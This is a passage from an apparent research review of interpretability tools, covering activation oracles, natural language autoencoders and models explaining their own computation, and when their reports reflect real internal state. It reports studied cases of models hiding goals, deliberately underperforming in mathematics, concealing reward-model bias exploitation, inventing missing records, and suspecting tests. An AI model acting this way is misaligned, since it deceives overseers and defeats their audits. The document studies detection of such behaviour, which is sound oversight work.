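For 15 solutions, the experimenters edited the reasoning before the turn so that Qwen would change course for a different reason, but left the tokens under the activations unchanged. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 cases, stayed the same in 5 and changed to something wrong in 2. In one of the 8 successes, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity, the edited version compared last digits, and the oracle's answer changed accordingly. But the words "units digit" came immediately before the activations, and in all 8 successes the oracle's answer repeated a nearby word. The successes therefore can't show whether the oracle is a translator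 or a text inverter. The 7 failures are more informative and suggest that the oracle often missed even the nearby text.

The oracle did better when choosing from four explanations, getting 66% correct compared with 47% for a language model that saw the same tokens. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

### Weak steering and preceding words

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports two successes that are harder to dismiss. In the first, the experimenters steered Qwen by adding a vector for "pirate" to its activations. At a strength of 0.5, Qwen greeted the user with "Ahoy, matey!", but at 0.15 its text was almost unchanged ("Thanks for asking about my day!"), and a language model that read the text did not detect the steering. Even at 0.15, the oracle described Qwen as contemplating "the mysteries of the sea".

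Text inversion can't explain this, because the text contained nothing about pirates. The oracle detected a change in the subject's state before it affected the output. However, this result covers only one concept, which LatentQA's training data uses as an example. Steering also resembles the secret-word audits, since narrow fine-tuning can add a similarly constant vector to the activations. The experimenters suggest this is why oracles do so well on fine-tuned subjects.

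The other success was in predicting words within Qwen's written reasoning. The oracle's overlap with the true words (F1, from 0 to 1) was 0.45 for preceding words and 0.38 for following words. A language model that saw only the tokens at the activations' positions scored 0.20 and 0.30. The oracle must therefore have used the activations, especially for the preceding words. But it read the input text from them, so this success also confirms that the oracle can do the text inversion that confounds the other tests.

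### Censored topics

In the experiment on censored knowledge, researchers asked Qwen about Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square protests and the detention of Uyghurs, then asked the oracle whether Qwen was hiding information. The table shows how many times the oracle detected censorship in three attempts per topic.

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen reading the text |
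|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiananmen | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Uyghurs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The nine attempts show that a correct answer here did not require activations, though they are too few to show that activations made the oracle worse. The oracle also distinguished sensitive topics from banal ones every time, but any reader who recognized the subject could do the same.

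### Predicting the effect of prompt edits

The largest test of oracles on ordinary models came in August 2026 from Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom had developed activation oracles. Their questions about prompt edits concern behaviour that nobody had planted. An automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), produces them in four steps:

1. It samples 30 responses from the subject to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
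2. An investigating model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
3. The investigator makes 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, one experiment at a time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new responses to each version.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and weakly supported cases drop out.

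In one case, Gemma-3-27B described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the names had caused the mistake.

Each investigation produced up to two edits that changed the behaviour and up to two that did not. The investigator had considered the ineffective edits promising, so they weren't easy to spot. Karvonen and colleagues then removed vague mechanisms, results that did not replicate and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs".

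A predicting agent read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could make up to five calls to one of three tools. With the activation oracle, it chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations without being asked a question, covered up to 32 positions per call. A sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a small number of labelled features, returned the 15 strongest features at each position the agent chose. The agent could not edit the prompt or alter activations, because that would amount to running the experiment.

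| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The scores are AUROCs for Gemma. No tool helped any agent, and two tools made Gemini perform worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the subject, with more or fewer tool calls, and after an automated overnight search for better prompts and settings.

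The agents did use the tools' output. The oracle changed Opus's verdict on about one claim in ten, usually towards "no effect", but it corrected mistakes about as often as it introduced them. To find out why, Karvonen and colleagues studied the autoencoder's descriptions, which don't depend on how well an agent asks its questions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but they stated a causal link between the two in only 3 of the 479 cases where one existed. Vaguer clues were more common for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%). But adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001, because the agent had already found nearly all of this information in the text.

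The activations may not contain the causal link, since it concerns what would happen with a different prompt. Gemma could represent "max" as an upper limit, and be misled by it, without representing anything about how it would behave if the name were different. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the link is missing, current tools fail to extract it, or agents use the tools badly. They also don't know how high a perfect reader of activations could score. Their result therefore shows that reading the transcript was just as useful for these questions, but not that the oracle simulated its answers.

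This account would explain the contrast with the secret-word audits. A planted secret shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that the prompt doesn't explain. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out from the rest of the prompt's content.

### Training on the results of the edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict, from text alone, whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved on new claims, including claims from a different source of prompts, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

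The training also carried over to planted hints. Before training, Qwen3-8B always claimed that removing a user's stated opinion would change its answer. Afterwards it claimed this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus. The larger model still claimed this in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, but never did so where it had not. When the models were trained to write free-form explanations, the explanations helped weak models predict the subject's behaviour but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

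To test whether a model draws on its own internal state when it makes such predictions, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then both on the same claims about Llama. In both cases, the model predicting the other did as well as the model predicting itself. The simplest explanation is that both learned how the model being predicted tends to behave, as any observer could. A model can therefore become much more accurate about itself without any sign that it reads its own state, although Karvonen and colleagues note that an advantage in predicting itself might appear only with more data.

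### Newer oracles and better measurements

Some of the poor results on Qwen 3 may come from giving the oracle too little to read, since the forum post's test used only a few positions. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a subject was about to change course, its score rose from 1.54 out of 5 with 5 positions to 1.94 with 20. With 20 positions it roughly matched Qwen3-8B reading the full text, and with 50 it did better.

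That comparison gives the oracle an advantage, because the text reader had no special training. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only copy on the same objective, and it scored about as well as the oracle. They have too little confidence in that run to consider it strong evidence, but no published comparison of this kind shows the oracle doing better. They also changed the training data, the layers and the strength of the inserted activations, and report a clear gain on their test in which identical tokens follow different text.

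Later oracles do well at classification. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.849 over five tasks for an oracle trained on a newer data mixture, including 0.829 for sycophancy. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the oracle used anything beyond the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a test that is harder to pass by text inversion. They tried an oracle on the false denials of models with hidden goals, after removing the written reasoning. The oracle separated these denials from honest answers with AUROCs between 0.80 and 1.00. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it caught between 13% and 99% of the lies of seven models, but only 6% (18 of 282) for the model that hides its deliberate underperformance in mathematics.

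Activation oracles can still guess from context when trained on a different objective. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* presents a model trained to write descriptions from which the activation can be reconstructed. Its descriptions were often plausible but were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

### Checks before trusting an answer

Suppose an auditor asks an oracle what goal a fine-tuned model is hiding, and the oracle names one. The easiest checks are to repeat the question without activations and to give the same question to a language model that sees the full text. The auditor should also run the same text through the model from before fine-tuning and ask the oracle about those activations. If the oracle read its answer from the fine-tuned model, it should give that answer only when it has that model's activations.

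Another check is to apply the whole procedure to models with other hidden behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses such mismatched pairs to estimate how often an audit appears to succeed by chance.

The auditor should ask a two-option question with the options in both orders. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this when asking whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

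Repeated sampling helps with open questions. In a secret-word test by Bauer and colleagues, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. In the 19.4% of cases where at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, 94.3% were right. But agreement only filters out unstable guesses, so an oracle would still pass if it always answered "the number 10" or always recovered the same nearby phrase.

An ordinary model has no earlier version without the secret to compare against. The auditor can instead keep the tokens whose activations the oracle reads fixed and change the text before them, as in the 15 edited solutions. The auditor should make sure that the new answer is not a word right next to those tokens. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that every evaluation of oracles include a control for text inversion and a run without activations.

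If the oracle finds no secret, these checks cannot establish that the model has none. The auditor would have to plant a known secret of the same kind in a copy of the model and see whether the oracle reports it.

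## Natural language autoencoders that invent details

Unlike an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder gets no question whose wording could give the answer away. It describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the method, and Anthropic used it to audit new Claude models before release. The explanations get many details of the input text wrong, but they have also revealed facts about the subject model that its text did not. An auditor therefore needs a way to tell invented details from those read from the activation.

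### Training a report to rebuild an activation

The two halves of the autoencoder, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, both start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer runs on a fixed prompt in which an activation $h$, from a middle or later layer of the subject, replaces the embedding of one placeholder token. It then writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$, and a learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of $h$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and train both models to minimize

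$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The FVE is 0 for always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If the average guess has an error of 0.50 and the explanations reduce it to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

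An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points, saved the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about a model's state, and a simulator could reproduce them as well as a translator could.

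Reinforcement learning comes next. In the version for open models, the verbalizer samples several explanations of each activation, and each explanation $z$ is given the reward $-\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$. Training makes explanations more likely if their reward is above the average for that activation. In the same step, the reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to reconstruct activations better from the new explanations. A penalty on the verbalizer for drifting from its warm-start wording helps keep the text in readable English. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. In early runs without the warm start, some explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

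The reconstruction objective is attractive as a defence against simulation because it requires no labels. A report should need to contain the information in a particular vector to rebuild it, and general knowledge alone should not be enough. In the vault scenario, the predictor's state includes the fact that the diamond is gone. A human simulator's report would leave that out, so the reconstruction should be less accurate.

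Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the score can establish only that a text is sufficient for reconstructing the activation. A passport number identifies a person without describing them, and a text can likewise lead the reconstructor to the right activation without being a true account of it. This could happen in at least three ways. The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code. The verbalizer might add false statements that the reconstructor has learned to ignore, without lowering the score. Or the verbalizer might repeat the full input, from which the reconstructor could in principle recompute the activation because it consists of the subject model's own early layers.

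Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out complete recitation by limiting explanations to under 500 tokens and training on longer texts, though some explanations still quote whole sentences. But even a short excerpt can be enough to reconstruct much of an activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the source, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that read activations from 12 positions.

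### Claims that the text does not support

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who sees a carrot. One of the autoencoder's explanations quoted an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that did not exist. To study such errors, they ran the Opus autoencoder on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check each verifiable claim about the input. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat through training, even as reconstruction improved.

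The verbalizer's claims about a text's theme were right more often than its claims about names or quotations, and most of its false claims were at least related to the subject. For example, its explanation of a passage on Korean historical records included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which did not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to details that recur.

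In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for open models. One judge saw the source text and marked each assertion in an explanation as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Another saw only the explanation and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

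| Subject model | Assertions unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they take up | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

One example shows how an explanation can get details wrong and still be useful. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation invents three different real names for him: Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. But it correctly conveys that the text has just revealed someone's real name and that the sentence may be about to end, which is enough information to choose among ten continuations.

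Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, and there the problem grew with training. The correlation between FVE and their confabulation index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index does not measure invention alone, because it averages the growth in unsupported assertions with the growth in writing defects such as repetition. Also, any two quantities that both rise during a training run will correlate. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction necessarily brings more invention.

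The disagreement with the flat rate in the Claude models is smaller than it sounds. The share of unsupported assertions rose by at most about 11 percentage points and ended at 78% to 84% in the retrained autoencoders, so roughly two thirds or more of the assertions must have been unsupported before reinforcement learning began. The warm start is a likely cause of this high initial share. Claude's summaries quote names and phrases from the text, which the activation at the last token need not contain. A verbalizer that learns to write such summaries learns to supply a name where one is expected, even if the activation doesn't contain it.

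*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tests how much the warm start matters by altering Claude's guesses in various ways before training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. The results were fairly robust to irrelevant statements and to a prevailing sentiment in the guesses. But an autoencoder that started from entirely implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as the normal ones, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This shows that a high FVE is no evidence that explanations are true, and that their plausibility comes largely from the examples Claude wrote. It doesn't show that ordinary explanations are false.

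### Unsupported by the text or false of the activation

Lek and colleagues point out that their measure checks whether the source text supports a claim, not whether the claim matches the subject's internal computation. A claim can be unsupported by the text but accurate about the computation, or the reverse.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the autoencoder's explanations described the user as Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. A judge comparing those explanations with the text would have had to mark that claim unsupported. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training data that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated foreign-language responses. The model had probably learned to look for a hidden native language, so the explanations were probably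 right about the model.

Plans raise the same difficulty. At the end of a couplet's first line, the model may already represent "rabbit" as the ending of the next line, even though nothing in the text supports that claim. Even the *Sillok* claim could accurately report an association, since a model processing text about Joseon records may well represent the best-known one. The opposite error can occur when a detail is in the text but is not retained in the activation. If the verbalizer guesses the detail correctly, the claim counts as supported even though it did not come from the activation.

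These cases can't account for most of the 76% to 93% error rates. Many of the false claims are explicitly about the text and include invented quotations, and one man gets three different names, which can't all be real. All these counts cover claims about the input, because a judge can check those. More worryingly, nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the subject believes or intends, which are the claims an auditor cares about.

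### Flipping one claim at a time

A different way to check a claim is to ask whether the reconstruction depends on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one by one and found that removing true ones did more damage than removing false ones, though the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced each claim with a false alternative instead. Let $c_0$ be the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. The score of an explanation $z$, and the drop when claim $c$ alone changes, are

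$$\tilde r(z) = \frac{\cos(\mathrm{AR}(z), h) - c_0}{1 - c_0}, \qquad \Delta(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

A claim is grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, here 0.05. A grounded claim can still be false, as one of Dingeto's examples shows. The example comes from a small model trained on stories that fill five slots in a template, so the correct value of every slot is known. In this story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The activation comes from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and the ending. The explanation scores 0.94.

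| Slot | Story | Explanation | Score after the flip | Drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.93 | 0.01 | True, not grounded |
| Place | forest | market | 0.84 | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.83 | 0.11 | False, grounded |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.80 | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.94 | 0.00 | False, not grounded |

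Four of the five claims are false, yet the score is excellent. Changing the one true claim barely affects the reconstruction, which depends on three of the false ones. It depends most on "paint", which names Mia's activity, a detail the model has not reached yet. The activation cannot contain that detail, so the word must be carrying some other information.

Dingeto calls such wording a private code. To confirm that the code was specific to the pair, Dingeto scored the same explanations with an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. The share of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the true claims kept their effect. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, in two story templates. This was the most likely failure for a penalty based on rebuilding the state, because the objective rewards any convention that helps the pair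 rebuild it.

The released autoencoders seem to fail for a more mundane reason. Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, whose explanations scored 0.84 on average. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded (95% interval 1.5% to 2.9%). The grounded share was 4.2% at a looser threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at a stricter threshold of 0.10. These results depend a good deal on the quality of the edits, since another editing model often rewrote surrounding material along with the claim, which inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold.

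Dingeto describes the 2% as a lower bound because the score is insensitive. In a control where the topic was known to be in the activation, the score recovered it only 28% of the time. If the flips missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% (2.1 divided by 0.28), which is still small. However, the control tested only topics, so its rate may not apply to names and dates.

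Most of the missing specifics were probably never in the activations. Probes on the same activations recovered specific facts about 6% of the time after correction for chance, against 18% for the gist. Under the earlier distinction between absent information and simulated answers, this verbalizer is mostly filling gaps with guesses, not withholding what it has read. The wording experiments support this, since they show that the reconstructor uses the general meaning of an explanation. Paraphrased explanations kept 89% of their score, but explanations with the content words masked kept only 4%.

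Paraphrasing should have destroyed a code that depended on particular words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a similar result for Claude, where translating explanations into French or shuffling their bullet points reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. So private codes have still been found only in small models on synthetic stories. The closest result on ordinary text comes from Dingeto's test of an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, a very small language model, where 48% of the stated words were grounded and only 6% were true.

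### True accounts against close rivals

The flip test measures what each part of an existing explanation contributes. Denamganaï tested whether an explanation helps to choose between two accounts of the same activation, which is the question a monitor would face. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn each account into a vector, then picked the account whose vector was closer to the real activation. This favours the autoencoder, because a human monitor never sees the activation.

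The right explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons with copies of itself in which one claim had been changed. With 35 conversations, the standard error on that second figure is 6.7 points, and the 95% interval of 47% to 73% includes chance. Six kinds of one-word swap that were not meant to make a claim false all gave results between 48% and 51%, so there may be a slight preference for true claims, similar to the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found by deletion.

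The angles involved show why training exerts so little pressure here. In one explanation, "trademark" became "copyright" and nothing else changed. An edit of that size moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the error it already has, so the distance to the true activation hardly changes. The reconstruction starts out about 22 degrees off, and a one-claim edit adds 0.06 degrees on average. For vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the squared error is

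$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

so one false claim raises the error from 0.1456 to 0.1464. An explanation of a different conversation adds 23.86 degrees and raises it to 0.607. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim intact adds 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the falsehood.

A weakness of Denamganaï's experiment is that it treats the verbalizer's own explanation as the true account. If most specific assertions in the Qwen explanations are unsupported, as Lek and colleagues found, then many of the edits replaced one false claim with another, and there was no reason to expect the original to do better. The 60.2% could therefore understate how well the reconstructor responds to true claims, but only because many of the explanations were already wrong before they were edited. All the rivals also concern facts about the conversation, so the result does not show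 how well claims about plans or intentions would fare.

### Concepts and attributes that the verbalizer does read

However, there is evidence that verbalizers report things they could not have got by reciting the input. In the cleanest case, Bazzani and Mossing ran Qwen3-8B on fixed documents while adding a vector for one of 58 concepts to its activations at layer 12, then checked whether the explanations mentioned the concept. The explanations did so more and more reliably over most of the training. Text inversion cannot account for this, because the source text contained no trace of the added vector. But an added vector is a strong, artificial signal, and a model's own passing thought may be much fainter.

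Bazzani and Mossing also looked for knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. They collected blog posts, extracts from old books and English essays by writers from various countries, and asked Qwen3-8B to name the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. They removed any texts that gave the answer away. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the request they tried, the model was more accurate when it answered from explanations of a few of its own activations than when it answered from the text itself.

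This reverses the usual result of the text-only comparison, where the text reader ties or wins. The explanations evidently contain information that Qwen fails to use when asked directly. It is less certain whether Qwen had drawn the conclusion itself. The verbalizer may have recovered clues from the activations and drawn the conclusion on its own. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contains clues that a good reader can use, and the verbalizer had been trained on summaries by another Claude model. The fair comparison would be with a copy of Qwen trained to write the same kind of summary from the text. Performance on book periods also declined after the first 100 training steps while reconstruction kept improving, another sign that the two goals diverge.

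The same study includes office tasks that Qwen cannot complete because a tool is broken, and keeps only the cases where Qwen invents the missing record without admitting it. Explanations of the invented passage sometimes used phrases such as "mock license records". On honest transcripts, about 1% of explanations gave a false alarm. Results varied too much between training runs for Bazzani and Mossing to compare autoencoders this way.

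### Suspicion of being tested

Auditors want to know whether a model suspects that it is in a test, because suspicion may make it behave better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each Claude Opus 4.6 response and marked the transcript as test-aware if any explanation referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were marked, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were marked, and both were about designing evaluations.

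Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the experiments were designed to change it. Adding a vector that represents being tested raised awareness of testing in the explanations in all six evaluations tried. Subtracting the vector lowered it. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, this awareness fell or stayed the same in every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

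The measure moved as predicted in all three comparisons, but steering is the strongest evidence because it puts the concept directly into the activations. Evaluation prompts are recognizable from their text, and although explanations sometimes named the benchmark, a reader of the text could do the same. Realism edits also change the text. Šekrst and Geld argue, however, that the verbalizer might be responding to how artificial a prompt is, or how it is formatted, and describing that as a belief about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves treat the measure as useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how suspicious the model is.

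The autoencoder's explanations can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus stated its suspicion more often than the explanations revealed it. Even the explanations of tokens next to a stated suspicion did not mention it.

### Steering with an edited explanation

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, an experimenter can edit an explanation and see whether the subject's behaviour follows. For the carrot couplet, Opus normally ends the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every "rabbit" in the explanation to "mouse", along with the related rhymes and the carrots. They reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

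$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z)}{\lVert \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

A second experiment avoids a problem with the first, where adding a mouse direction might make a model write about mice regardless of what it had been planning. A system prompt hinted that even numbers earned a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered a single token of the prompt. This made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than steering with a random vector of the same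 kind. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the setup did not reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

These experiments most directly test the reconstructor. If the verbalizer had merely guessed "rabbit" from the carrot and the rhyme, the edit would still produce a vector pointing from rabbits towards mice, and steering would still work. Šekrst and Geld make a related point about the numbers: the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had announced a penalty. The results show that explanations and activations share a vocabulary that affects behaviour, but not whether the verbalizer read the original explanation from the activations or guessed it.

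In a test on mathematics, the experimenters asked three open models to answer competition problems immediately, with no written working, and verbalized the last activation before the answer. The explanations occasionally seemed to show part of the calculation. For the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma's explanation gave the formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer 2. But coherent reasoning was rare. Only 2 of the explanations for Gemma's 763 wrong answers clearly pointed to a mistake that could have caused the error. The experimenters also could not rule out that the verbalizer had guessed the problem and the answer and made up the steps between them.

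They also chose 65 explanations that seemed to reveal a mistake, edited the mistake out and steered Gemma with the difference. This corrected 11 answers, while steering with the vector from another problem, chosen at random, corrected 10. Apparently almost any such vector would have worked about as well, so an experimenter who tried only the matching vectors might have credited the explanations.

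### An audit without the training data

The most practical evidence comes from an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a planted secret. The model first trained on invented documents about a fictional research paper. The paper lists 52 biases of reward models, which are the systems that score answers during training. The model then learned to exploit most of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal the reason. To find the root cause, an AI agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws in reward models.

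Agents with the autoencoder succeeded in some runs without access to the training data. Agents had not done this reliably with earlier tools, and a sparse autoencoder did not help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found an explanation that described this as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder did not help agents find more of the individual quirks. It raised their success rate when they could search all the training data, but not when they could search only the data from the first stage. In that data, they often found the documents about the fictional paper almost immediately.

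No one would infer any of this from a chocolate recipe, so text inversion is not a plausible explanation. Stored knowledge is plausible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the autoencoder from the compromised model. They trained it on generic text, but the verbalizer's weights already held some knowledge of the fictional paper. The verbalizer could have detected a chocolate recipe and recalled the rest, as Li and colleagues' explainers recalled details about invented people that only the explainers had learned about.

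However, a second autoencoder also started from the compromised model but read a later layer. It mentioned specific biases but not reward models. If recall alone had produced the term "reward models", the second autoencoder should have used it too. The difference suggests that the earlier layer's activations contributed to the term's appearance, and other researchers had already located a feature for reward-model bias at that layer.

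The verbalizer may have decoded the secret from the model's activations or produced it from its own weights. The difference matters little to an auditor who only wants the secret, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe. One could test this by running the same recipe through the model from before it learned the secret and giving those activations to the same verbalizer. If the explanation still mentions reward models, the verbalizer is drawing on its own weights.

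## Models that explain their own computation from general knowledge

When a model explains its own computation, the subject and the reporter share all their weights, so a tester can't teach them different facts and check which ones the report reflects. The model can attend to its earlier activations as it writes, so an accurate report is possible. But its training data also contains many human explanations of how to do things, and it can repeat one of those instead.

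### How Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds two-digit numbers. They built a replacement model, which swaps the model's neurons for 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and drew a graph of which features drive which others on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, the graph has two paths that run in parallel:

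- The rough path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for "near 36 plus near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
- The exact path handles only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 feed a lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5".

Together they give 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched methods for the chat. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but learned to add by a separate process, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

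A language model that had never done the sum could have written this explanation from the question and the answer. The explanation is partly right, since the exact path does combine 6 and 9, but the graph shows no carrying.

The graph is a hypothesis about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from such graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured a small part of the computation. The lookup feature has better support, because they also intervened on the model. In a citation where the same feature helps to predict the year 1995, they replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", and the prediction changed to 1998. A carrying step could still exist in the computation that the graph leaves out.

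Nobody had trained the model to report its circuits, and people who ask "how did you get that?" often want a method they can check. The example therefore shows that a model without this training can give a fluent, arithmetically valid explanation that misdescribes its mechanism. It does not show whether a model could learn to describe the mechanism correctly.

Models also fall back on general knowledge when they predict their own behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a programming problem was to call certain built-in functions. It answered 92%, reasoning from what programmers usually do (`max()` is the idiomatic choice), but it called one of the functions in only one of five samples.

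### Comparing the model with an outsider

The standard test for self-access brings in a second model. Experimenters train the target model $T$ to answer questions about itself, train another model $M$ on the same questions and answers about $T$, and compare their scores $S$ on new questions:

$$\text{own-model advantage} = S(T \text{ about } T) - S(M \text{ about } T).$$

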